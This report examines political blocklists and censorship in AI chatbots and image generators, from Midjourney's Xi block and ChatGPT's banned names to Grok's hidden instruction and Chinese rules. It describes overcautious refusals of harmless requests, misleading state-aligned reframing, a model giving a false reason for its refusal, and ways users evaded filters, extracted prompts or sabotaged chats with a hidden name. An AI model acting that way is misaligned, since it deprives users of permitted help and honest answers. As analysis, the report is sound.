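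Apple also gives guidelines to the people who rate its trained models' responses, and these would not appear in any blocklist. 9to5Mac's *Apple denies Politico report on AI guideline changes* summarizes Politico's investigation of Transperfect, a contractor with about 200 people in Barcelona who assess Apple's models. Politico compared the guidelines these workers used from 2024 with a version Apple issued in March 2025. MobileSyrup (2025) notes that the new version arrived shortly after Trump returned to office.

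The new guidelines added diversity policies, vaccines, elections, Gaza, Crimea, Kashmir and Taiwan to a list of "sensitive" topics that already included gun control and LGBTQ+ rights. They dropped sections on "intolerance" and "systemic racism". They gave more detail on how to handle material about Trump but did not change how the model should ultimately treat him.

Apple called claims that it had shifted its approach or policy "completely false" and said it regularly updates its topics to improve its models. Transperfect also denied the claims and said it had received more than 70 updates in the past year, none of which changed any policy. Neither company denied the specific edits. AppleInsider took Apple's side and treated the changes as routine maintenance that Politico had made to look political.

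Both readings have some support. The changes on diversity and racism match what the new administration was demanding of American companies, and Apple had an obvious interest in staying on good terms with it. Kashmir and Crimea fit that explanation less well, and look more like additions any global company would make in an ordinary update. Labeling a topic "sensitive" doesn't mean the model refuses to discuss it. To show that the guidelines led to political blocks, someone would have to ask versions of the model from before and after March 2025 the same questions and compare the answers.

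## Political blocks found by users of online services

When a blocklist is on a provider's server, users have to infer its entries from refusals, usually a few at a time, and the provider may suspend them for trying. OpenAI and Midjourney did not publish the lists behind the blocks described here.

The clearest cases of political censorship are Midjourney's block on pictures of Xi Jinping and a hidden instruction in the chatbot Grok that shielded Elon Musk and Donald Trump. Most of the other blocks look like clumsy attempts to avoid war pictures, gore and lawsuits.

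### DALL·E 2

The user who started *Ukraine prohibited as a keyword* had typed "Canada", "France", "Wales" and several other country names without trouble before "Ukraine" triggered a warning. The user had made more than 10,000 images in a little over a month and had learned by trial and error which words to avoid. The names of the painter Camille Pissarro and the poet Emily Dickinson had also triggered warnings. The user guessed that the filter was matching "piss" in "Pissarro" and "dick" in "Dickinson".

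The guess is consistent with a crude filter that looks for a string of letters anywhere in a prompt, even inside a longer word. Programmers call this the Scunthorpe problem, after an English town whose residents had trouble registering with AOL in 1996 because its name contains an obscenity. This problem can't explain the warning for "Ukraine", which contains no rude word.

A likelier explanation is that OpenAI was applying its published rules. Its 2022 content policy for DALL·E 2 banned pictures related to "major ongoing geopolitical events" as a form of deception, and Russia had invaded Ukraine that February. Blocking the country's name would be a blunt way to apply that rule. Since most of the fighting was in Ukraine, the rule would also explain why another user found that DALL·E blocked Ukrainian city names but not Russian ones. If so, the block was political but meant to protect people,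 and OpenAI had published the rule without disclosing the blocked word. The warning was a false positive, since the user had only wanted a portrait of a Ukrainian person.

This block was separate from OpenAI's exclusion of users in Ukraine and had a different cause. Mostaque combined the two when he accused OpenAI of banning both Ukrainians and Ukrainian content.

In the thread, the user asked OpenAI to publish its list of prohibited words, or at least to add a search box for checking whether a word was acceptable. Nobody from OpenAI replied in the thread. A search box would make it easy to extract the whole list, but OpenAI could have limited how many words each account could look up, such as 20 a day. Without a search box, people had to test words on the real service, where warnings could lead to a ban. *Mapping the Stochastic Penal Colony* calls DALL·E 2's moderation "exhaustively punitive"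 because it threatens users with bans.

DALL·E 2 and Midjourney also refused The Intercept's request for a picture of abortion pills. According to Radio Free's *AI Art Sites Censor Prompts About Abortion*, a repost of The Intercept's article, Midjourney's other banned words included "cervix", "fallopian tubes", "sperm", "condom" and "speculum", but not "liver", "kidney" or "stethoscope".

These entries relate more to sexual anatomy than to the abortion debate. Bill Howe, an AI researcher at the University of Washington, thought the companies were "playing whack-a-mole" with words that produced offensive pictures, because that was cheaper than fixing the model. He thought they weren't deliberately censoring information about women's health. One user's experiment supports his view. Midjourney blocked "gynecological exam", but the British spelling, "gynaecological", got past the filter and produced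 pictures of nudity and injured bodies, which Midjourney had good reason to block.

The blocks still had a political effect. In 2023, a year after the US Supreme Court ended the national right to abortion, an activist couldn't name the subject of a poster in a prompt. People could get around this with metaphors, as opponents of abortion did. One user had made a picture of a fried egg with an embryo in the yolk. The evidence suggests that the blocks were meant to prevent sexual and gory images, and that their political effect was at worst the result of carelessness.

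In March 2025, OpenAI ended its general block on pictures of adult public figures, including politicians, and let those who object opt out. Its system card for ChatGPT Images 2.5 still has a political category of forbidden images. The opt-out rule also creates a new list of names, which a politician who dislikes being caricatured could ask to join.

### Midjourney

Midjourney began blocking pictures of Xi Jinping in 2022. The block became widely known in 2023, when The Washington Post reported what the company's founder, David Holz, had written about it on the chat service Discord. PetaPixel then asked Midjourney for "a photorealistic portrait of Joe Biden surrounded by Disney characters" and got the image. When PetaPixel replaced Biden's name with Xi's, Midjourney returned the message "The phrase 'President Xi' is banned" and warned that users who got around the filter could lose access.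 PetaPixel reported that Xi was the only world leader whose likeness the service banned.

Holz explained the block by writing that political satire in China is "pretty not-okay" and would at some point "endanger people in china from using the service", which could mean that they would lose access or that they would be in danger. He thought "random people" making fun of Chinese politics added very little, so the drawbacks outweighed the benefits.

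This argument has some merit. If Beijing had cut off Midjourney, many Chinese artists and designers would have lost a useful tool, while someone in Chicago who wanted to mock Xi could have used another program or drawn him by hand.

Sarah McLaughlin of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, an American free speech group, criticizes Midjourney's rule against Chinese political satire in Techdirt's *Midjourney CEO Says ‘Political Satire In China Is Pretty Not Okay’*. She points out that the company stood to gain from keeping its Chinese users, and that some of those users might want to satirize their own government. The rule also applied worldwide, including in the United States. She asks whether satire of India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, would be next if Midjourney wanted access to India.

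Midjourney could have applied the block only in China, as social media companies sometimes do with posts that break one country's laws. That might not have satisfied Beijing, because a picture made outside China can embarrass Xi just as much. But a company that accepts this reasoning will end up applying the strictest government's rules to everyone.

The block was political censorship, and the motive is unusually clear because Holz stated it. He did not say that the Chinese government had asked for the block, and there is no sign that it had.

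Techdirt also reports that Holz would not publish the list of restricted terms, which included "Afghanistan". It gives no reason, but his wish to "minimize drama" may explain the refusal. Secrecy did little to stop evasion. The error message quoted the banned phrase, so anyone could confirm a guess with one prompt, and PetaPixel saw users get around the block by rearranging their wording. But secrecy did hide the overall pattern, since someone would have had to try every other leader to check whether Xi was the only one protected.

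In 2024 Midjourney also blocked pictures of Joe Biden and Donald Trump before the US presidential election. Nover reports in *Midjourney quiets down politics* that Holz told users at an event that he didn't "really care about political speech" and didn't want to spend all his time policing it. A few weeks earlier, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, had tried to make election disinformation with several popular image generators. It succeeded in 41% of attempts overall and 65% with Midjourney, the worst result of any tool it tested. The pictures included Biden ill in a hospital bed, Trump in a jail cell and a box of ballots in a dumpster.

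The timing suggests that bad publicity prompted the block, and Holz's explanation suggests that he also wanted less work. The block was political censorship as this report defines the term, because Midjourney blocked the two men for being candidates. But it was much milder than the block on Xi, because it covered both sides and Holz announced it.

Midjourney also blocked harmless pictures. When Nover's publication asked for Biden and Trump shaking hands, the service replied, "Our AI moderator thinks this prompt is probably against our community standards." A year earlier, it would have named the banned phrase. Holz had told The Intercept in 2023 that he was testing a system that would be "much smarter and won't rely on 'banned words'". Such a filter should make fewer mistakes with medical terms, but users learn less about what it blocks, and there may no longer be a list to publish. Midjourney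 also changed its terms of service to forbid making images for political campaigns or to influence an election, which at least gives users a written rule.

### The names ChatGPT would not write

In late November 2024, people noticed that ChatGPT could not write the name "David Mayer". It stopped with the message "I'm unable to produce a response" and ended the conversation.

Users' tests showed roughly where the block was. 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* reports that the block also occurred when someone asked ChatGPT to read "reyam divad" from right to left. That prompt doesn't contain the name, so the filter was apparently checking ChatGPT's answer. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) adds that the names caused no trouble for developers who used OpenAI's models directly, so the filter was part of the ChatGPT product and not something the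 model had learned in training.

People on social media pooled their discoveries and found five more names. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* goes through the possible reasons:

| Name | Who he is | Likely reason for the block |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Brian Hood | Australian mayor | Threatened to sue after ChatGPT falsely said he had gone to prison for bribery |
| Jonathan Turley | Law professor and Fox News contributor | Complained that ChatGPT had invented a sexual harassment claim against him |
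| Guido Scorza | Italian data protection expert | Asked OpenAI to delete his data |
| Jonathan Zittrain | Harvard law professor who writes about AI | Unknown |
| David Faber | Unclear | Unknown |
| David Mayer | Unclear, since many people share the name | A mistake, according to OpenAI |

OpenAI told The Guardian that one of its tools had "mistakenly flagged" the name David Mayer, and it lifted that block. It also said that ChatGPT may withhold some information about people to protect their privacy. It did not answer Ars Technica's questions about the other names.

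The privacy explanation fits Hood, Turley and Scorza, who had all objected to what ChatGPT said or stored about them. Hood's case is the best documented. He had exposed corporate wrongdoing, but ChatGPT falsely described him as the criminal. The dispute ended in April 2023 when OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements, and Ars Technica found his name blocked within a few months.

Ars Technica reporter Benj Edwards concluded that the filter began with that settlement and exists to stop ChatGPT from making up claims about people. Techdirt objected that this was speculation. Edwards replied in the comments that OpenAI reads his articles and had not disputed them, but a company's silence is weak evidence. His explanation also fits some cases poorly. Turley never sued and says OpenAI never contacted him, while ChatGPT could output the name of Mark Walters, who did sue OpenAI for defamation.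 Zittrain had made no complaint. Complaints are still the best explanation for three of the names, but OpenAI evidently didn't apply a consistent rule.

Without an explanation for the blocks, people proposed political ones. Several threads on a Reddit conspiracy forum claimed, without evidence, that the blocked man was David Mayer de Rothschild, an heir to the banking family. The other names gave more grounds for suspicion. Turley had testified to Congress against impeaching Trump, and Scorza sat on the board of Italy's data protection authority, which had temporarily banned ChatGPT in 2023. Someone who knew only those two facts could have plausibly argued that OpenAI was silencing a conservative and punishing a regulator, but Scorza's own request had apparently led to the block on his name.

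Some of these blocks had a political effect, whatever the motive. If a resident of Hood's town had asked for help with a letter to the mayor, the conversation would have ended when his name came up. OpenAI could have stopped the false claim about bribery without blocking an elected official's name.

The case also supplied a new argument for keeping the lists secret, because people who know an entry can use it to sabotage someone else's conversation. Riley Goodside, who worked at Scale AI, showed that ChatGPT would stop when it read a picture of a math problem with "David Mayer" written on it in faint letters. Ars Technica noted that a website owner might keep ChatGPT away from a page by adding a blocked name to it. Such sabotage was possible only because the filter ended the whole conversation instead of leaving out the name and continuing.

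The blocks drew attention to the people on the list instead of protecting their privacy. Far more people read about Brian Hood because ChatGPT broke than would have read his name in a list on OpenAI's website.

### Grok's instruction about Musk and Trump

The case of Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, involved a hidden instruction rather than a blocklist. In February 2025 xAI released Grok 3, which could display its reasoning before answering. Within a week a user asked it who spread the most disinformation on X, Musk's social network. The displayed reasoning mentioned an instruction to ignore all sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Other users then got Grok to print its hidden instructions, which included that line.

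Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, confirmed on X that the instruction was real. He wrote that an employee had added it without asking anyone, thinking it would help, and that Musk was not involved. xAI removed it after people pointed it out. Babuschkin added that the employee had come from OpenAI and had not yet absorbed xAI's culture.

Because this was reframing, it was much harder to notice than a refusal. A user who had turned off the reasoning display would have seen a fluent answer about disinformation with some of the evidence missing. People discovered the instruction only because xAI chose to show the model's reasoning.

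The instruction was clearly political, because it removed one kind of criticism of two named men, Musk, who owned the company, and the US president, for whom he was then working. It is less clear who chose it. The quick removal fits Babuschkin's account of an employee acting alone, but xAI would probably have removed the instruction just as quickly if it had ordered the change and been caught. Even if his account is true, one employee could change what Grok told millions of people about the company's owner, and no one at xAI stopped it.

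Babuschkin also said that xAI deliberately left Grok's instructions unprotected so that users could see them. At the time, though, users could see them only by getting Grok to reveal them. In May 2025 an unauthorized change made Grok bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, and xAI then began publishing the instructions on GitHub, a site for sharing code.

In July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic remarks on X. xAI had published Grok's instructions, so outsiders could read a recent line telling it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, which xAI then deleted. Being able to read the instructions made the argument over the cause much shorter than the one about ChatGPT's blocked names. But readers still have to trust that Grok is using the published instructions, and they can't tell from them what it learned in training.

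### American models and authoritarian leaders

In August 2026 a series of reports accused American models of refusing to criticize dictators. A typical headline was Hindustan Times' *Chinese censorship is leaking into answers from American AI* (2026). OECD's *US AI Models Exhibit Censorship and Bias on Authoritarian Topics*, an AI incident database entry with an AI-generated summary, described the behavior as "Chinese-style censorship".

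The main study behind these reports is the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). In March 2026 the Board tested ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, which is now SpaceXAI, according to Engadget's *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression*. It chose five countries that actively enforce laws against criticizing the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that don't (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US).

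In each country, the Board picked four targets: a named leader, an office such as "the King", an institution or ruling party, and the government in general. It made seven requests about each target and sent each request to every model five times. Two requests asked for critical material (a protest flyer and a satirical limerick), three asked for a yes-or-no opinion, and two asked for material that justified or depicted violence. The Board had 13,524 responses left after technical failures.

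The models refused 34% of requests for critical material about the restrictive countries and 14% about the permissive ones. *Chilling Political Dissent* (Calvert, 2026) reports a figure of 45% for China alone. In a statistical analysis that allowed for differences between models, countries and targets, the odds of a refusal were about 8.6 times higher for restrictive countries. The plausible range is wide, from 2.75 to 27.1, but even the low end is a substantial difference.

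There was no such gap for the other requests. The models refused 41% of the opinion questions and more than 90% of the violent requests for both groups of countries.

The averages also hide big differences between models. The Board's text gives both refusal rates for eight of the ten:

| Model | Permissive countries | Restrictive countries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
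| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

The accusation fits Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Pro, but not American models in general. GPT-5.2 refused requests about both groups almost equally often, and Grok 4 Fast wrote everything requested. Google's two models behaved quite differently, so a single company policy can't easily explain the results.

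The Board's explanation, local law, doesn't account well for the results on Taiwan and Turkey either. Taiwan is a free country, but it had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5% of requests for critical material about Taiwan, compared with 7.5% for the other permissive countries. A likelier cause is that the models had learned to treat anything close to a dispute with China as sensitive. Turkey punishes people for insulting the president, yet Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick wrote every flyer about President Erdoğan.

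The Board's table on Taiwan appears to mislabel some of the models. It gives Gemini 3 Flash a refusal rate of 25% for Taiwan and 2.6% for the other four permissive countries, although the text says this model never refused. The average across all five would be (25 + 4 × 2.6) ÷ 5 = 7.1%, which matches the text's figure for DeepSeek-V3. The same calculation suggests that the table also swaps the other Google and DeepSeek rows, and the two OpenAI rows. The labels for Anthropic's models seem correct.

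The refusals in the study probably came from the models' training rather than a blocklist. The Board used the models through Google's and Microsoft's cloud services with their optional content filters switched off, and it received no error codes for blocked content. The refusals were also inconsistent. Gemini 3 Pro refused only three of five identical requests for a flyer about Xi, whereas a filter that matched his name would have stopped all five. The Board didn't test the companies' apps, which might have their own blocklists, like the one in ChatGPT that included Brian Hood's name.

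The models' explanations don't help identify the cause of a refusal. When Claude Sonnet 4 refused to make a flyer about Erdoğan, its response stated that the rule "applies to any political figure, regardless of country." Yet it made all five flyers about Trump and all five about King Charles. Someone who saw only the refusal would have wrongly believed that the rule covered all political figures equally.

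The Board calls the pattern "censorship-by-proxy" and gives the example of demonstrators in Brisbane who want a flyer about events in China. But its prompt included the words "There is a protest in {jurisdiction}," with the country's name filled in. Although the requests came from Australia, their text didn't mention it. A request for a flyer against the king for a protest in Thailand could reasonably be read as coming from someone in Thailand, where insulting the king can mean up to 15 years in prison.

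Other results fit this more innocent explanation. The models refused to write limericks less often than flyers, which are riskier to hand out. When they advised against protesting, 57% of their explanations mentioned "risk" for restrictive countries, compared with 12% for permissive countries. The Board could have tested this explanation by adding "I live in Brisbane" to the prompt. If the models had still refused, its case would be much stronger.

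Even if a service blocked content to protect its users, the block would still be political. User safety also would not explain the blocking in Taiwan, where people are not imprisoned for making a flyer about the president.

The Board says it cannot determine the cause and lists several possibilities, including biases in the training data, later training and deliberate restrictions. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, describes a separate study in *Nature* that tested the first possibility. The researchers further trained Meta's older model Llama 2 on 6,400 news items scripted by the Chinese state. The retrained model gave a more Beijing-friendly answer than the original almost 80% of the time.

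Researchers couldn't retrain closed models, so they asked the models the same political questions in Chinese and English. The Chinese answer was more favorable to China's leaders and institutions 88.2% of the time for Claude Opus and 84% for GPT-4o. In an example from ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026), ChatGPT was asked whether China is a democracy. It said in English that people don't generally consider China one, but in Chinese it said that this depends on the definition.

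This is good evidence that a government can influence a foreign chatbot without contacting the company, by filling the Chinese-language internet with its own version of the news. The researchers found no sign that any government had done so to influence chatbots. This kind of influence may not explain the Board's results, though, because the Board asked all its questions in English.

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI did not respond to Osmonbekov's questions about the two studies, and Meta declined to comment.

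## Blocklists required by the Chinese state

The Chinese government's published rules require chatbots to block political content, so the reason for the blocking is public. Providers don't publish the lists they use to comply.

### The 2023 rules

The main rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services (*生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法*). The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, issued them with six other government bodies on July 10, 2023, and they took effect on August 15. They apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. A company that develops a model but doesn't offer it to the public there is exempt.

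*Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) summarizes the main provisions. Article 4 requires generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and bans content that incites subversion or separatism, harms the nation's image, or undermines "national unity and social stability". Under Article 17, providers of services that could shape public opinion or mobilize people must complete a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the regulator before launch. By the regulator's count, 238 services did so in 2024. Companies that break the rules face penalties under China's existing laws on cybersecurity and data.

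The regulator also checks services after launch. From April to July 2025, it ran a campaign against the misuse of AI, and it reported that companies such as 360 had become more accurate at "blocking politically sensitive and pornographic content".

Blocks that companies add to comply with Article 4's political bans are state-ordered political censorship. But the article is vague, so companies have to decide whether, for example, a question about a food safety scandal might harm the nation's image.

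### Keyword libraries and test questions

A national standard gives companies more detail. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), numbered GB/T 45654-2025, came out on April 25 and took effect on November 1, 2025. Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, DeepSeek and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security helped draft it. A predecessor from February 2024, translated by the Georgetown University research center CSET, already had sections on keyword libraries and on questions for testing refusals.

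A keyword library is a blocklist under another name. The standard's main text requires providers to check what users type with "keywords, classification models, and other means". An appendix on how to assess a service gives the numbers:

| What the provider prepares | Minimum size | Updates | Passing result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keyword library | 10,000 keywords | Weekly | None given |
| Questions for testing the model's output | 2,000 | Monthly | At least 90% of answers contain none of 31 listed risks |
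| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | Monthly | It refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | Monthly | It refuses at most 5% |

The library has to cover 17 of the 31 risks. Eight of these concern socialist core values and need at least 200 keywords each, and nine concern discrimination and need at least 100 each. These minimums add up to 2,500 keywords, so the provider decides how to fill the other 7,500.

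Three of the eight risks are plainly political: subversion, threats to national security or the national image, and separatism or social instability. Violence, obscenity and pornography are grouped as a single risk. A library of exactly 10,000 keywords could meet the standard with anywhere from 600 to 8,100 of them under the three political risks. Someone who knew only that a provider met the standard could not tell how much of its list was political.

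These numbers are not strictly binding, because the "T" in GB/T marks a recommended standard and the appendix is "for reference". But according to its introduction, the standard supports the filing process, so a company that wants approval has a good reason to meet the numbers. CSET's translators doubt that the government can enforce the standard's more demanding parts, because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

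The limit on refusals may matter more than the size of the library. Assessors draw at least 300 questions from each of two sets, one of forbidden questions and one of permitted ones. If they draw 300 from each, the model must refuse at least 285 of the forbidden questions and no more than 15 of the permitted ones. The permitted questions must include some about China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", so a company can't comply by refusing to discuss politics.

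Suppose an assessor asks why the government sent troops into a particular region. If the question is in the permitted set, both a refusal and an answer that harms the national image count against the model. A fluent answer in the government's own terms passes both tests. Many permitted questions have honest answers that no official would object to. When a question has no such answer, a model scores better by reframing the issue, although the standard doesn't instruct companies to mislead anyone.

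### Who sees the lists

Officials see a company's blocked keywords before it releases its service to the public. An official guide from the city of Guangzhou, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, lists blocked keywords and test questions among the materials a company must submit. The provincial internet regulator reviews and tests the service, then the national regulator reviews it again. If the service fails, the company must change the documents or the model and try again. The regulator publishes a filing number once the service passes.

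The company must also provide test accounts with and without its moderation layer. Officials can put the same question to both and see whether the layer or the model itself caused a refusal. Independent researchers can rarely do this with a closed service.

Users learn much less. The standard requires a provider to tell them the service's purpose and limitations, what personal information it collects, and a summary of the models and algorithms it uses. The provider must also announce that it will suspend people who repeatedly enter "illegal or unhealthy information". It doesn't have to publish the keywords, so users can lose access for typing words from a list that only the company and officials have read.

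The usual argument that publishing a blocklist helps people evade it applies here, but it justifies secrecy only if the block itself is justified. A published list, updated every week, would also show what companies believe the government doesn't want people to discuss.

When a model runs on a phone or computer, the standard requires the provider to check its output on the device with "technologies such as keyword libraries" and update them regularly. This could make some lists easier to recover, because outsiders could do it the way Kauffman recovered Apple's keyboard list.

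### Refusals by Chinese and American models

Researchers do not have the lists, so they have to study what the models do. Pan and Xu wrote 145 questions about Chinese politics, mostly in the form "Please tell me about" a person, event or law. They took the subjects from posts that Chinese censors had removed, Human Rights Watch reports, and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked individually. They asked four Chinese and five American models the questions in 2023 and 2025, usually repeating each question 100 times.

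BaiChuan refused 60% of the questions asked in Chinese, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. None of the American models, which were versions of GPT and Llama, refused more than 2.8%.

The difference in accuracy was smaller. Pan and Xu counted an answer as completely inaccurate if it left out the key facts, such as that Gao Yu is a journalist whom the authorities arrested. The rate was about 22% for DeepSeek and 8% for BaiChuan, compared with 6% to 10% for the GPT models. In a statistical analysis in their supplement, Pan and Xu write that Chinese models were significantly less accurate than GPT-3.5. But in their table, BaiChuan and ChatGLM are only 2.2 and 2.5 percentage points behind it, both within the margin of error.

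Some of the wrong answers look like censorship. Asked about Wei Jingsheng, a democracy activist, one Chinese model answered that no official information described him as a democracy activist. Another described China's internet controls as a way to create "a clean space" and didn't mention the national firewall. But one called Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel laureate, a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology. It's hard to see why a censor would want that answer. Chinese websites had deleted so much about Liu that the model's training data may have contained little about him, which may have led it to fabricate an answer.

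Pan and Xu tested whether something other than regulation could explain the refusals, such as weaker technology or Chinese customers who wanted more cautious chatbots. They picked out 30 questions on less sensitive subjects, including Xi Jinping, China's charity law and the novel *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Under either explanation, the gap should have been similar on these questions, but it was much smaller. BaiChuan most often refused questions about democracy movements, followed by ethnic issues and protests, but rarely refused those about China's leaders. Midjourney, an American company, was stricter about Xi and blocked pictures of him outright.

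They also compared Chinese and English versions of the questions. If the models had learned their reluctance to answer from Chinese websites, it should have been much weaker in English. All the models refused somewhat more often in Chinese, but this difference was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models. The timing of ChatGLM's release is a further hint. The version they tested came out before the Interim Measures took effect, and it refused far less than the later Chinese models.

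This makes regulation the most likely main cause of the refusals, but the evidence is incomplete. Pan and Xu confirmed that a subject was less sensitive by checking that Baidu, a censored Chinese search engine, had information about it. A model trained on Chinese websites would also have had more material on those subjects, so the comparison is stronger evidence against weak technology than against missing training data. ChatGLM's academic origins might also explain its openness just as well as its release date does.

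Pan and Xu acknowledge that their study can't prove that regulation caused the refusals. They used developer interfaces, so the results may not match what people see in the companies' apps. Ernie Bot's app, for example, sometimes suggested a change of subject and erased the conversation.

The blocks also catch harmless requests. DeepSeek refused to give Pan and Xu travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall. They suggest that the reason, which a tourist would be unlikely to guess, may have been a nearby rock inscription praising Mao Zedong.

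### From refusal to reframing

Counting only refusals misses answers that reframe the subject. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) counted both in *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*. Their August 2026 audit covered nine vision-language models, which can answer questions about pictures. Seven were Chinese, and the other two were Meta's Llama and Pixtral, from the French company Mistral.

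The researchers collected 200 pictures on subjects such as Tibet, Hong Kong and the Tiananmen protests. In 21,708 trials, they asked the models in Chinese or English to describe a picture or to introduce a subject by name. They scored each response separately for refusal and for "state-aligned framing", meaning that it advanced the government's official account. One response described the column of tanks near Tiananmen Square in 1989 as a "military parade". Another described a detention facility in Xinjiang as a vocational training center.

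Two AI models scored all the responses, and three human experts scored a sample of 200. The experts often disagreed about what counted as state-aligned. Both models missed more than half of the cases that at least two experts identified, but were usually right when they flagged one. The reported rates are therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

The most striking result came from four generations of Alibaba's Qwen models:

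| Model | Release | Refusals | State-aligned reframing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | August 2024 | 9.0% | 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | January 2025 | 5.4% | 7.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | September 2025 | 2.0% | 21.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | November 2025 | 4.6% | 33.0% |

The newest Qwen model gave the government's version in a third of its responses. Measuring only refusals would miss this and make Qwen appear to have become more open, although refusals rose again in the last generation.

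A published blocklist would not reveal this reframing. If "Tank Man", the name for the protester who stood in front of the tanks, were on Alibaba's list, readers could see the entry and users would get a refusal. But a model that learned in training to call the tanks a parade would do so without an entry on the list. Deleting "Tank Man" would then make the list look more liberal, even though users would get a false answer instead of a refusal. Searching responses for telltale words also misses most reframing. Yang and colleagues found that it caught 73% of refusals but only 4.6% of the reframing.

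Between the first and last generations, refusals fell by 4.4 percentage points and reframing rose by 28.2. Most of the new reframing must therefore have replaced ordinary answers, such as vague or incomplete descriptions, rather than refusals. The researchers describe the change as a migration from refusal to reframing, which doesn't quite fit these figures.

One possible reason is that the newer models are better at recognizing pictures. A model that identifies a picture only as "vehicles on a road" has nothing to reframe. The audit provides some support for this, since reframing across all nine models was much more common when the researchers named a subject in text (36.5%) than when they showed a picture of it (9.8%). The newer Qwen models also wrote much longer descriptions, which left more room for slanted remarks.

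Yang and colleagues admit that they can't separate several possible causes. The later models are larger, the last one has a different architecture, and Alibaba may have changed its training policy at any point. To compare Qwen3.5 fairly with the others, the researchers also turned off its reasoning mode. That mode is on by default, so ordinary users may get different answers.

Four generations are also too few for a convincing statistical trend. Four numbers can come in 24 orders, and two of those rise or fall steadily, so a perfect trend would appear by chance 2 times in 24 (0.083). Yang and colleagues report this figure, which is the lowest that four models could produce and still misses the usual threshold of 0.05.

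The evidence that regulation caused the reframing is weaker than the evidence about refusals. The Chinese models reframed 18.4% of the time on sensitive pictures and 3.5% on harmless ones, compared with 5.9% and 0.4% for the two non-Chinese models. The gap in percentage points is about four times larger for sensitive pictures, which is consistent with political control. The ratio between the two groups is larger for harmless pictures, but it is based on only two reframed responses by the non-Chinese models. The size of the overall difference also depended on the AI judge used, and the difference wasn't statistically significant when the researchers compared whole models.

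The standard's limit on refusals would explain why a company might prefer reframing, but not the timing, because the February 2024 document already had a section on refusal questions and all four Qwen models came out after it.

### Filters on the server and habits in the weights

In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) studied the released weights of DeepSeek-R1, so no filter on DeepSeek's servers could affect the results, and found that its answers were still censored.

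R1 normally writes out its reasoning before answering. On sensitive subjects, it often skipped this step and either refused to answer or gave a stock statement of the official position. When the researchers asked about the history of Taiwan's independence movement, it replied that Taiwan had belonged to China since ancient times and that reunification would surely come.

The researchers collected 10,030 English questions that R1 censored but that three other models did not treat as harmful. R1 answered 97.3% of them with a stock statement and refused the other 2.7%. These figures don't measure how often R1 censors, because the researchers kept only the questions it censored. The stock statements resemble reframing but are easier to spot, since they are full of slogans and the reasoning is missing.

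R1 had apparently learned to avoid certain questions, and was not simply reacting to forbidden words. Naseh and colleagues took 1,965 articles that had disappeared from the Chinese internet, translated them into English, and asked R1 to summarize them or translate them into another language. They found no censorship in the results, whereas a filter that searched for "Tiananmen" would have stopped any article that contained the word.

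Very little training can create such a habit. The researchers retrained a small Qwen model on 1,000 ordinary examples plus 30 of R1's censored answers about Taiwan, and it then censored 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan. It also began to censor questions on other sensitive subjects that none of the 30 examples covered. Even a company that published all its training examples would therefore not disclose everything its model had learned to avoid.

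Alibaba evidently added a filter to QwQ-32B on its own website, because the model was much stricter there than when Naseh and colleagues ran it themselves. The downloaded model clearly refused only 13 of the 10,030 questions, and most of those 13 were about Tiananmen. The count includes only clear refusals, so the model may have reframed some of its other answers. The researchers give no refusal rate for the website.

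An investigator would therefore need to examine both parts. One who tested only the downloaded model would miss the filter on QwQ's website, and one who read only DeepSeek's keyword library would miss what R1 learned in training. To remove what R1 had learned, Perplexity, an American AI search company, had to retrain it on 40,000 prompts covering about 300 censored topics. The retrained model showed no sign of either kind of censorship on the 10,030 questions.

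### State media in the training data

China's rules for AI companies can't explain one result of the vision-language audit. Llama and Pixtral, which no Chinese regulator supervises, gave state-aligned answers 1.6% of the time in English but 6.4% in Chinese. *State media control influences large language models*, a *Nature* study by Waight, Yang and colleagues, provides a likely explanation. It found that Claude and GPT models gave more favorable answers about China's leaders in Chinese than in English.

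The researchers searched CulturaX, a public collection of web pages for training language models, for text that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the Chinese-language part, shared long passages with such text, about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular leaders or political institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who excluded those sites would still include most of the material.

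OpenAI and Anthropic don't disclose their training data, but their models seem to have been trained on the same material. Waight and colleagues took 20-word phrases typical of state media and gave the models the first ten words of each. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases correctly.

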